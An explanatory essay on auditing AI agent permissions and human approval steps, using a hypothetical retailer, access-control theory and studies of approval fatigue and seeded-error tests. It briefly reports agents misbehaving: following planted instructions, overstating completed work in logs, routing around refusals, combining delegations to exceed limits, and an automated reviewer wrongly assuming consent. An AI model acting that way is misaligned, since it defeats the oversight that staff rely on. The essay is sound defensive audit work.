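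ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is already in force. Zuplo describes it as a governance standard that does not supply technical controls. Help Net Security interprets it as a reason to register each agent, review it periodically, retire it when nobody needs it and make every meaningful action traceable to an identity. A certificate would therefore be some evidence that the retailer knows which agents it has and who is responsible for them, but weak evidence that the payment gateway blocks a $600 refund.

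The next table applies each set of criteria to the limit on who may receive the email agent's messages.

| Criteria | Closest requirement | What the auditor still has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's agent identity principles | Minimal, temporary and revocable access | The permitted recipients, and how long the access may last |
| NIST's overlays for agents | None published | Everything |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for buyers | Security boundaries, with checks on policy, training, approval, monitoring and suppliers | The boundary, and a test that tries to cross it |
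| ISO/IEC 42001, as Help Net Security applies it | Registration, review and traceable actions | The limit itself, and where software enforces it |

Rittenhouse and Johnson say that if a person cannot retrieve a record through a company's normal application, an agent acting for that person should not be able to retrieve it either. An auditor can test this by logging in as a customer, noting which orders are visible, and asking the agent for one that is not. AWS has a commercial interest in this area because it sells services for building and securing agents, but anyone can apply the rule with any company's products. The rule limits what an agent can read but does not address where the agent may send it.

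For now, someone has to turn the general requirements into specific ones for each audit. If the retailer does this alone, it can choose limits that its system already meets. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should be able to define criteria instead of only checking those the company selected. This reduces the retailer's influence, but different auditors might set different limits, making their reports harder for a customer to compare. As a reasonable compromise, the retailer could draft the criteria from its own policy and the auditor could add whatever is missing. They should agree on the wording before testing starts and publish it with the result.

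The agreed version for the email agent might require that the mail service reject any recipient other than the address on the order, that each credential expire within an hour, and that no message leave more than five minutes after a stop order. The times are judgements, and another company could defend different ones. But a reader can see what the retailer promised, and an auditor can check whether it kept the promise.

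## Testing whether permissions bound what the agent can do

Suppose the retailer and its auditor have agreed that the mail service must reject any recipient other than the address on the order. The quarter's emails show only the addresses the agent used, so the auditor needs another test to find out whether the agent could send email to an address that isn't on the order.

### Observed and enabled effects

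An *observed* effect occurred during a test or left a trace in the records. An *enabled* effect is anything the agent's credentials and the surrounding rules would allow, whether or not the agent causes it. Access control concerns enabled effects, because a limit has to hold whatever the model does.

Benchmarks for agents mostly report what agents did during the test. AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives agents office, banking and travel tasks in which some of the text they read contains instructions that didn't come from the user. It counts separately how many tasks an agent completes and how many of the planted instructions it carries out. ToolPrivBench, a 2026 benchmark that Zhou and Zhang describe, tests whether agents choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. Both show how an agent behaves, but an agent can do well either because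 it never tried anything forbidden or because something stopped it.

| | Controls would block the request | Controls would allow the request |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent never makes it** | No harm, and the limit works | No harm yet, and there is no limit |
| **Agent makes it** | No harm, though the model needs attention | Unauthorized effect |

A benchmark that counts only harmful outcomes gives the same score to three of these four cases. Suppose the auditor sends the refund agent 500 messages that ask for more than $200, and no such refund occurs. If the model declined every time, the payment gateway never received a request, so the auditor has learned nothing about the gateway. If the agent had instead tried 50 forbidden refunds and all 50 failed, it would look worse, but the auditor would have much better evidence that the retailer's money was safe.

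### The scripted caller

An auditor can exclude the model's judgement from the test by replacing the model with a short program. The test runs in a copy of the system with invented customers and a payment service that moves no money. The program uses the agent's credentials and request format to attempt each forbidden operation in turn. Because the model is not involved, anything that blocks a request must be outside it.

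Suppose the retailer's four agents (for refunds, email, purchasing and payables) can reach services with 50 operations between them, which makes 200 pairs of agent and operation. If the written grants permit 18 of these, the script tries the other 182, which takes minutes. Many of the requests will seem pointless, such as the email agent trying to approve an invoice, but trying every pair also tests the store-credit tool that everyone had forgotten.

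The script should also make the 18 permitted requests, because a crashed gateway would block every forbidden refund too. The auditor should then switch off the service that holds the rules and rerun all the requests, because some software allows requests when it cannot check them. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) gives an example of the safer design, a product-review agent that leaves reviews pending whenever its policy service is unavailable.

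After each request, the auditor checks the payment and mail services' own records for an effect, because an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened. The script should send requests directly to those services as well as through the harness. If the harness enforces the $200 limit but the payment service accepts the same credential from anywhere, the limit applies only to requests that go through the harness.

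An auditor usually needs to try each request only once if the permission check is fixed software that compares two numbers. If a second language model screens outgoing emails, its answer may vary, so the auditor has to repeat the attempt. Song would require prohibitions to hold in all of a set number of trials before a release.

A script can try every operation, but it can't try every amount, address and combination of circumstances. It can request $200, $200.01 and $1 million and still miss an exception that applies only to orders from one country. The auditor needs a proof to cover every possible request.

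### The 1976 result

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether a computer could always work out if a right might spread to someone who should not have it. They modelled an access-control system as a table with a row for each *subject*, such as a person or a running program, and a column for each *object*, such as a file or another subject. The cell P[s, o] lists the rights that subject s has over object o.

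Commands change the table. A command checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a fixed series of steps, each of which adds or deletes a right or creates or destroys a subject or object. The retailer might have these two:

create_helper(a, b): create subject b; enter *own* into P[a, b]

share_refund(a, b): if *own* ∈ P[a, b] and *refund* ∈ P[a, payments], enter *refund* into P[b, payments]

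One command lets an agent create a helper, and another lets it share its work with a helper it owns. Each looks sensible alone, but if the refund agent runs them in that order, a program that nobody at the retailer knows about can issue refunds. In the 1976 paper's terms, the right has *leaked*, and a starting table is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Since owners often share access on purpose, Harrison and colleagues recommend removing trusted subjects from the table before checking whether it is safe.

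Anyone can find the leak by inspection when there are only two commands. If there were a hundred, a program could try every sequence of them, but the search may never end because each new helper adds a row to the access matrix. Harrison and colleagues proved that no method works in every case.

They did this by making an access-control system imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and rewriting one symbol at a time according to fixed rules. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Each subject in the access-control system represents one cell of the tape and owns the subject for the next cell. A right that the subject holds over itself represents the symbol in its cell. The subject at the machine's current position also holds a right over itself that represents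 the machine's state. If the tape reads W, X, Y, Z and the machine is at the second cell in state q, the second subject holds the rights X and q over itself.

Each move of the Turing machine becomes a command that deletes the old rights and enters the new ones. When the machine runs out of tape, a command creates another subject. The right that represents the final state therefore leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that could detect every leak cannot exist, because it could also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

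Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later found two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper, but the central result still holds. It also questioned the paper's definition of a leak, which counts as a leak the return of a right that someone had at the start and then lost. The problem remains undecidable under the more natural definition, in which the right must appear somewhere it was absent at the start.

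The proof does not rule out checking a particular system. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to one in programming languages, where people prove that particular grammars are unambiguous even though no general method works for every grammar. They also found two restricted cases that a computer can always decide. In the first, each command performs only one step. Few real systems qualify, because a single command then cannot both create a file and make someone its owner. In the second, commands can't create anything, but finding the answer may take impractically long. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in the same year for which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size.

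In an agent system, much of the difficulty comes from letting agents create other agents and pass rights to them. If the retailer fixes its list of agents and lets only named staff change the agents' permissions, the auditor has the simpler task of determining what the current rules allow.

### Policies that software can check completely

Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon's AWS, makes it possible to answer that simpler question exactly. Its designers left out loops and other features that would make some questions about a policy unanswerable. Cedar allows a request if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. AWS gives an example question, whether a policy could ever let someone other than the owner view a resource.

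Suppose one of the retailer's rules permits the refund agent to refund up to $200 to a card, and another, which the finance team added later, permits every customer-service agent to issue store credit. The auditor wants to know whether the rules could ever allow more than $200 without approval. Software translates the rules into a formula A(x), which is true for exactly those requests x that they allow. It translates the prohibition into F(x), which is true for every request above $200 without approval. A program called a solver then looks for a request that makes both true:

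A(x) ∧ F(x)

If no such request exists, the limit holds for every amount, agent and order. Here the solver would find one, perhaps the refund agent issuing $900 in store credit. The retailer could then add a rule forbidding any payment above $200 without approval, and rerun the check.

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes how AWS makes sure that such checks are themselves correct. The translation into formulas is easy to get subtly wrong, and a mistake could hide a real violation. AWS therefore wrote machine-checked proofs for five of its analyses, and the proofs exposed bugs during development. In tests on eight example applications, each query took under 20 milliseconds to prepare and under 40 to solve. The analyses found likely mistakes in the policies of three applications.

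AWS was testing its own language, so its choice of examples may be biased. Bias is much less of a concern for the proofs, because AWS published them and anyone can rerun them. The guarantee still depends on the solver, which the proofs do not cover.

Checking each policy separately can give the wrong answer when several apply to one request. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a user called Ace in one company's account who wants to read a photo in another company's account. The photo owner's policy grants access to Ace's company without mentioning Ace, and the administrator of Ace's account has given him permission to read the photos. AWS allows the request because of the two policies together. An auditor who checked only the photo owner's policy would wrongly conclude that Ace can't see the photos.

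Barnett and colleagues, who work at AWS, built a model of how AWS policies combine and compared its results with those of the real authorization software and with the official documentation. The unusual cases they found led AWS to change the documentation. An auditor should therefore be wary of relying on a manual to work out what a set of policies allows, even if the manual comes from the company that built the software.

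A proof about the rules also assumes that the facts they refer to are true. A rule that limits emails to the address on the order gives no protection if the agent can edit that address. The solver also cannot show whether every payment is checked against the rules, so the auditor still needs the scripted caller to test that.

### A delegated grant never exceeds its parent

The refund agent hands work to the email agent, and what it passes on should never exceed what it holds. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, use the usual name for this narrowing, *attenuation*. If G₀ is the retailer's grant to the refund agent, and G₁ and G₂ are the grants passed down from it, then

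G₂ ⊆ G₁ ⊆ G₀

To test whether the refund agent can pass on more access than it has, the script acts as that agent and requests credentials for the email agent. Each request exceeds the refund agent's own permissions in one respect, such as an extra operation, a different customer's order or a later expiry date. Comparing lists of operations is not enough, because "read orders" could appear on both lists even if the refund agent can read only one order and the email agent can read them all.

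The rule applies only to authority that the refund agent passes on. The email agent can send messages even though the refund agent cannot, because the retailer granted the email agent that permission directly. The auditor should therefore trace each of the email agent's permissions to whoever granted it. If nobody can say where a permission came from, the auditor should report it even if it seems harmless.

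A grant can also come to exceed its parent later, if the parent is reduced. Ibrahim and Li, researchers at Huawei, point out that the contents of an access token stay fixed once a system has issued it. They propose that the system check each request against the agent's own identity and the authority it inherits at that moment. The auditor can test for this by giving the email agent access to ten orders through the refund agent, then reducing the refund agent's grant to one order. If the script can still read the other nine with the old credential, the system checked the delegation only when the delegation began.

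### Two agents cannot jointly exceed a limit

To test the $5,000 daily limit, the auditor sets the test copy's total to $4,800 and has two scripted callers request $150 each at the same moment. Exactly one should succeed. A single attempt is weak evidence, because the fault appears only if both requests arrive between the check and the payment. If that happens in 1% of attempts, the auditor would miss the fault about 60% of the time with 50 attempts and less than 1% of the time with 500. Adding a short pause after the check in the test copy is more reliable, because the second request then always arrives during the pause.

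The limit can also fail without a timing problem if it applies to each agent separately. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two others, each of which may also buy one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two items. At the retailer, five copies of the refund agent with separate daily allowances of $2,000 could pay out $10,000 a day. The auditor should add up the allowances and check that store credit and card refunds count towards the same total.

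Unanswered requests are harder to count. The auditor can have the test payment service make a $150 payment but withhold the confirmation. The system should keep that $150 reserved, because releasing it could let another agent spend it again. But if unconfirmed amounts stayed reserved forever, a few lost confirmations would stop the day's refunds, so someone has to check with the payment service whether the payment went through.

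Surapani and colleagues identify run-time enforcement and limits on aggregation as the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. They connect aggregation with information flow, where a limit is harder to define than for money. An agent allowed to look up any single order could collect most of the retailer's customer list over a quarter without any one lookup breaking a rule.

### A revoked grant stops new actions

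When staff withdraw a grant, some of the agent's work will be unfinished. The auditor should place a scripted request at each stage listed in the table, give the stop order, and then check what happened to each request.

| Stage when the grant ends | What should happen | Where the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet requested | The gateway rejects it | Gateway and payment records |
| Waiting in the retailer's own queue | The gateway checks the grant again and rejects it | The queue, then the payment records |
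| Submitted but not complete | The payment service cancels it if it can, and staff know if it cannot | The payment service's status for that request |
| Timed out, result unknown | No retry, and the amount stays reserved until someone finds out | The payment service's answer about the original request |
| Complete | The payment stands unless staff recover the money | The payment records |

Zhou and Zhang note that services may be able to cancel a submitted request, recognise a duplicate or report whether a request went through, but many can do only some of these things. The auditor should test the retailer's actual payment service where possible, since a substitute may have functions that the real one lacks.

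When a result is unknown, Song distinguishes between a search of the payment records that finds no refund and a search that fails because the service did not respond. Only the first is evidence that no refund was paid, and only if the records are complete and up to date. An audit script that treats a failed search as "no refund" would report that the refund was stopped even though it may have been paid.

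An agent may also have authority from more than one source. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a proposal in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of delegation remains valid. If the email agent also works for the delivery team, ending the refund agent's delegation should stop the email agent from writing about refunds but not about parcels. Ending the delegation could disrupt deliveries by removing too much access, or leave part of the refund grant in force, so the auditor has to test for both.

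### The tested settings match production

Passing a test in the test copy is only useful if the copy has the same controls as the live system. The auditor can use software to list each system's gateway version and rules, accepted credentials, tool definitions and model, then compare the two lists. Song recommends keeping a single record of each release's prompts, tools, knowledge sources and policies, which would supply much of this information. Some differences are unavoidable, such as the invented customers in the test copy, but the retailer should be able to explain every one.

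Two systems can behave differently even when their lists match. Barnett and colleagues' method helps here because it compares the systems' answers instead of their descriptions. The auditor can send the same few hundred requests to the rule-checking software in both systems, asking only whether it would allow each one, and investigate any disagreement.

With the retailer's consent, the auditor can also make a few forbidden but harmless requests in production. For example, the script could try to send a blank message about a dummy order through the live mail service to the auditor's address. If the message arrives, the limit has failed, but no customer has lost anything.

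### Who can alter the policy

In the 1976 model, commands that enter new rights are part of the system, and the auditor should treat the retailer's procedures for changing grants as part of the system too. The script uses each agent's credentials to attempt changes that should all fail: editing the gateway's rules, the agent's own instructions, the list of tools and the log, and issuing the agent a new credential.

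An audit should also test whether the agent can change the facts the rules depend on. If the refund agent can correct a customer's email address, it can in effect choose who receives the email agent's replies. The retailer might reasonably want an agent to correct addresses. In that case, the mail service could wait to use a new address until the customer confirms it from the old one.

Some agents need a way to ask for more authority during a task. Zhou and Zhang cite Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a policy and requires approval before expanding what the policy allows. The auditor should test whether the agent can gain the added permissions without approval, and whether they end with the task.

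The least obvious route may be through the engineers' own tools. Suppose the retailer uses a coding agent to maintain the gateway, and software automatically installs any change that passes its tests. The coding agent can then raise the $200 limit without holding a payment credential. The auditor should use the coding agent's account to make a harmless change to a rule in the test copy, then check whether the change takes effect before a person approves it.

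### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Zhou and Zhang's 2026 survey compares permission systems by what they check and what they rely on, rather than by how many forbidden requests they block. The best-known figures come from the AgentDojo benchmark, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich used in 2025 to test CaMeL. CaMeL keeps an agent's planning separate from the untrusted text the agent reads, and checks a policy before each tool call. With its security guarantee in force, it completed 77% of the tasks, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% completed by an agent without the defence.

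Also in 2025, Tianneng Shi of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues reported that Progent reduced the success rate of attacks to zero on AgentDojo and two other benchmarks, with little loss of useful work. This is encouraging, but people who write rules for a benchmark can see which tasks the agent will face, while the retailer has to write its rules before seeing its customers' emails.

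Both teams tested their own systems, but they used a public benchmark, which gave them less freedom to choose easy tests and lets others repeat the work. Their results are therefore stronger evidence than a company's report that it passed a private test. Both results depend on the models tested, and a more capable model might fail fewer tasks or find more ways to use an overly broad permission.

The share of attacks that succeed also depends on both the model's behaviour and the strength of the controls. For access control, the more useful figures are the share of forbidden requests that the controls block and the share of permitted requests that they wrongly reject. Zhou and Zhang propose benchmarks that would record both, along with the permissions an agent holds but never uses. These averages can still mislead. If the retailer's gateway blocks 180 of the 182 forbidden operations, its block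 rate is 98.9%, but one of the two it allows might be issuing unlimited store credit.

### Whether tight permissions make agents useless

Companies use agents to handle work that nobody has planned in detail. Ibrahim and Li consider it infeasible to list every operation an agent might need. Suppose the retailer's rules wrongly block 2% of the 40,000 actions its agents take each quarter. Staff would have to deal with 800 interruptions, some involving annoyed customers. At three minutes each, that would take 40 hours.

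How much useful work the rules block depends heavily on what they restrict. A refund agent working as intended rarely needs to pay more than $200 or write to a stranger, so limits on money and recipients should block little useful work. Limits on reading block more, because the agent may need an old order or a supplier's notice to understand a complaint. The objection that rules block useful work is therefore strongest for reading, where a mistake usually does less damage unless the record contains something like a home address.

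Several designs reduce this burden. Ibrahim and Li would restrict which resources an agent can access instead of listing the operations it may perform, so that an agent could, for example, edit proposals but not budgets. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving the agent limited access to explore before it settles on a plan. They also suggest letting one approval cover several related steps, provided its conditions still hold.

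An auditor can report how many permitted requests were wrongly rejected as well as how many forbidden ones got through. If the retailer sees only how many forbidden requests got through, it has a reason to tighten every rule, and each extra rejection may become another approval request. Its staff already answer 1,200 approval requests a quarter, and people who receive too many may start to approve them without reading.

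## Testing whether human approval governs what happens

The retailer's staff approved 1,140 requests in the quarter and refused 60. These decisions are useful only if they control what the agents do and the staff can recognise a request they ought to refuse. An auditor can check what the agents did against the payment service's records. The staff's judgement needs a separate test, because an approved bad refund looks the same in those records as a good one.

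### Refusal safety and authorization completeness

*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sets two requirements for an approval step. *Refusal safety* means that nothing a person has refused takes effect afterwards. An agent that pays a refused refund breaks this rule even if it later reverses the payment. *Authorization completeness* means that the system carries out every action a person has approved, within a set limit such as an hour or a number of steps, as long as the action is still valid and possible.

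Let D be the effects that a person refused, and A the approved actions that are still valid and possible. Let E(t) be everything the system has done between the decision and time t, including anything it later undid, and let H be the limit. Then:

Refusal safety: E(t) ∩ D = ∅ (no refused effect has occurred), for every t

Authorization completeness: A ⊆ E(H)

A system can easily prevent every refused effect or complete every approved action if it doesn't have to do both. Deng and colleagues showed this by running two dummy systems on 100 test cases. The system that never acted prevented all 100 refused effects but completed none of the approved actions, while the system that always acted completed all 100 approved actions but also produced all 100 refused effects.

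Completeness can also matter for safety, because an approved action may prevent harm. Suppose someone has used a stolen card to place two orders for kettles, and staff approve the agent's request to cancel both. If one cancellation gets lost, that order still ships, even though the agent never ignored a refusal.

### Approving and refusing the same request

Deng and colleagues tested three language models with simulated shop tools that change orders, addresses and payments. They prepared 100 situations in which an agent had proposed an action and was waiting for an answer. Each model faced each situation twice from the same starting state, once with an approval and once with a refusal. The researchers then checked the shop's records to see what had changed, rather than relying on the model's account.

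The models completed 293 of the 300 approved requests and carried out none of the 300 refused ones. In five of the seven unfinished cases, the model asked for confirmation again. One of these repeated checks may have been justified, since the model had found a price difference the customer ought to know about. In one of the other two cases, a model confused the address on a customer's profile with the address on an order. In the other, a model lost track of an approved exchange during a longer conversation.

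A larger run of 3,300 approvals gave almost the same completion rate, 97.9%. The researchers also tried rewording the approval to restate exactly what it covered. With the new wording, one model finished all 150 of its runs on a matched set of tasks, up from 142, but another showed no clear benefit. Better wording may therefore help only some models.

In 72 cases, the refusal came with a reason to ignore it, such as an urgent delivery or an earlier, broader consent. The models respected all 72 refusals and finished the other work they were allowed to do. This is encouraging, but a small failure rate could still produce zero failures in a few hundred tries.

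### Failures outside the model

The same study found much worse results in the software around the models. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions. The tested version recorded each approval correctly, but it never put the approved action back in the schedule if the work had paused where parallel branches meet or where the software chooses the next step. After the researchers repaired this code, all 672 approved actions went through. CrewAI carried out none of the 672 refused actions before or after the repair, so an audit of refusals alone would have missed the fault.

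Google's Agent Development Kit lost approvals for another reason. When someone approved two cancellations in a single reply, only one took place. This happened in all three tasks and with all three models. Both cancellations took place when the person approved them in separate replies. Two other frameworks, OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangGraph, lost no approved work in a smaller set of tests.

A third framework, Agno, carried out actions after a person had withdrawn approval. In four tests with each model, someone approved a bank transfer, then cancelled it and approved a different one before the agent resumed. The old transfer went through every time, because the software acted on the stored approval before it read the new message. Agno also made transfers that someone had approved only if a reserve stayed in the account, even though another payment had already used up the reserve. A system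 can therefore lack refusal safety even if its model never acts against a refusal.

Deng and colleagues also examined public workflows for n8n, a tool that links apps and AI models into automatic sequences. They found 59 that they could run with both an approval and a refusal. In four of these, the protected action still took place after the refusal. One sent a customer a reply, another queued a video for production, and a third published a social media post, all without checking the person's answer. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch wrote "Approved" in the status field. All four contained a visible approval step, so an auditor who only inspected the design would have passed them.

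These rates do not estimate how often approval fails in real companies. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, and workflows whose approval paths they could interpret. The 672 CrewAI approvals came from 42 tasks repeated under different conditions, so the 50% failure rate probably reflects the choice of conditions more than ordinary use. The faults are also specific to particular software versions. But one reproducible failure is enough to show that having an approval step is weak evidence that the step works.

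### Running the paired test at the retailer

The auditor can copy the retailer's test system just before staff decide on a $600 refund, then approve the refund in one copy and refuse it in the other. If the approved copy doesn't pay the refund, the lack of payment in the refused copy is weak evidence that the refusal stopped it, because the refund may have been impossible anyway. Other pairs of copies should cover the situations that caused trouble in the study: two approvals in one reply, a restart before the agent resumes, an approval that staff withdraw, and an order that changes while the request is waiting.

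When a decision and its effect don't match, the records usually show where to look, as Deng and colleagues explain.

| What the records show | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| Staff approved, but the agent never requested the payment | The model, or the information the harness gave it |
| The agent requested the payment, but the request never reached the payment service | The harness, especially where it pauses and resumes |
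| Staff refused, but the payment service paid | The rule that should act on the answer |
| Staff changed their decision, but the payment service followed the old one | How the harness stores and replaces decisions |

Before testing, the retailer has to say what a refusal covers. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee described refusing several permission requests, after which the agent tried a different approach and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the intended limit. Trying a different approach is often useful, for example if the agent can finish the job without a confidential file. But a staff member who refuses a $600 refund may mean "not this amount" or "no refund on this order", and the approval screen should make them choose. The auditor can then search the quarter's payment records for later refunds on the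 60 refused orders and judge each one against what the staff member meant.

The auditor should also match the 1,140 approvals with payments. If the retailer's agents failed to complete approved actions as often as the models in the paired test did, about 27 customers would be waiting for money that staff had agreed to pay.

### How often people approve

Most of the data on approval habits comes from coding agents, because they ask for permission so often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article that draws on Anthropic's research, says that new users let the agent approve everything itself in about 20% of sessions, and that users with 750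 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was still 61% among developers who carefully checked the code their agents wrote. It was 70% among those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents and 43% among those who didn't, and a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents. Although people seldom exaggerate their carelessness, the exact figures are uncertain because the respondents were volunteers describing their own habits.

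None of this proves that the approvals were wrong. The retailer's staff approved 95% of requests, and those requests may all have been sound. Testing whether reviewers notice bad requests requires knowing which requests are bad.

### Experiments with planted errors

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated reviewer, so they are a designer's assessment of its own product. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own systems might refuse such commands more often.

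Reviewers did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones and allowed 94% of the necessary ones, taking about eight seconds per action. They may have approved some of the excessive actions deliberately. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested step that many people would welcome, but only about a fifth let it announce the trip publicly.

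The gap between 13.6% and 60% probably has several causes. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of 18 actions, while Anthropic's testers read computer commands in much longer sessions. The retailer can't assume that either figure applies to its own staff.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, is not always strong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged tissue samples and then saw an AI system's advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they replaced a correct judgement with the system's wrong one, and in another 29 the advice led them to correct a mistake. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so the rate when the advice was wrong must be higher than 7%. Still, the experts usually kept their own view, perhaps because they had formed it before seeing the advice. The retailer could similarly have staff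 enter the refund they think a customer is owed before they see the agent's figure.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers agent-written code that sometimes contained a fault the supplied checks didn't reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an auditor can learn very little from reviewers' stated confidence. Time was more informative, since programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it.

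### Seeding requests at the retailer

The same method works in a live approval queue. The auditor writes bad requests and mixes them with the real ones over several weeks. Some should be obvious, such as a $2,000 refund for a $45 kettle, and others subtle, such as a claim on an order that the retailer has already refunded. The auditor should also include valid requests that look unusual, because a reviewer could catch every bad request by refusing everything. The payment gateway keeps a list of the test requests, hidden from staff, and discards any that they approve, so no money moves.

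| Measure | How the auditor gets it | What a poor result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Bad seeded requests refused, divided by all bad ones | Staff lack time, knowledge or the right information |
| False refusals | Sound seeded requests refused, divided by all sound ones | Staff refuse when in doubt, or the rules are unclear |
| Time per decision | From opening the request to answering it | Staff answer before they could have read the evidence |
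| Workload | Requests per hour, and each request's place in the shift | Detection falls as the queue grows |

Suppose staff refuse 24 of 40 bad requests, a detection rate of 60%, and 1 of 40 sound ones, a false-refusal rate of 2.5%. The auditor can use these rates to reinterpret the real figures. If B of the quarter's 1,200 real requests were bad, the expected number of refusals is:

0.6B + 0.025(1,200 − B) = 60

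This gives a B of about 52. Staff would have refused about 31 bad requests and 29 sound ones, and approved 21 bad ones. Nearly half of the 60 refusals would have been mistakes, so the number of refusals would not show the retailer that its team was careful. The calculation assumes that the seeded requests are about as hard to judge as the real ones, and 40 of each is a small sample, so the result is only a rough guide.

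Seeding can change the behaviour it measures. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers caught half of the hidden faults that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after a correct task in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an obvious failure makes people more careful only briefly. The auditor should therefore space out the seeded requests and not tell staff about a missed one until the test is over.

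Staff should know that tests take place, though not when. The retailer should also promise not to punish individuals for the results. Otherwise staff may protect themselves by refusing anything unusual, which would make customers wait longer for money they are owed.

### What the reviewer sees

Detection depends heavily on what the approval prompt shows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of agent designs, found that most approval prompts in commercial use show a raw command on a single line, which may name a script without showing what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given enough information to judge the action.

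At the retailer, the auditor checks that the order, amount, recipient and payment method on the approval screen exactly match those in the request that reached the payment service. If the agent changes any of them after approval, the gateway should reject the payment until someone approves the new version.

The facts on the approval screen should come from the order database, not from the agent's own account. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people supervise an agent that uses a web browser. One participant asked it to order extra food, read in its log that it had added three items, and believed this although the basket contained only two. The researchers then designed a clearer display, and 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved and they were more confident than before when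 they missed an error. A redesigned approval screen therefore needs its own round of seeded requests, even if staff like it.

An agent's explanation can also make a bad request more convincing. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automated reviewer for this reason, after finding that the reviewer performed worse when it could see both the explanations and the tools' output. The auditor could include the refund agent's reasons with half of the seeded requests and omit them from the rest, to test whether the reasons help or mislead staff.

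### Competence and standing to refuse

A reviewer may see all the relevant information and still not understand it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the least skilled programmers fixed 17% of the hidden faults and the most skilled fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. Staff who approve refunds therefore need to know when the retailer owes one, and training them to use the approval tool does not replace that knowledge.

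The auditor can check whether staff missed bad requests from lack of knowledge or lack of attention by giving them some of those requests again in a quiet room, with no queue. If staff still miss the requests, they probably need training or clearer rules. If they catch requests they missed during a shift, the workload is more likely to be the cause.

Staff also need the authority to refuse. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* linked repeated approvals to tiredness and pressure to deliver, so a long record of approvals does not show that people trust the agent. At the retailer, a customer-service worker with a target of 40 closed cases a day loses time with every refusal, because the customer will write again. The auditor should find out how managers measure staff, how many of the 60 refusals managers later overturned, and whether anyone recorded why. A manager may be right to overturn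 a refusal, but if managers overturn nearly all of them, the staff are not really making the decision.

### Fewer requests or an automated reviewer

If people tire of approving actions, asking them less often might help. Yan tested this by letting one group set rules in advance: always allow, always ask or never allow. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per person, but this group blocked only 40% of the excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The cause is uncertain because Yan did not assign everyone to the groups at random and the rules determined which prompts people saw. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that the limits were already in place.

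Asking users to approve larger decisions may work better than asking about individual actions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. But a plan contains more to disagree with, and users may reject it over matters of taste, so the difference is only suggestive.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between answering every prompt and letting a second language model decide, with little control over that model. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that both it and the testers faced. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, usually because it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic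 still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

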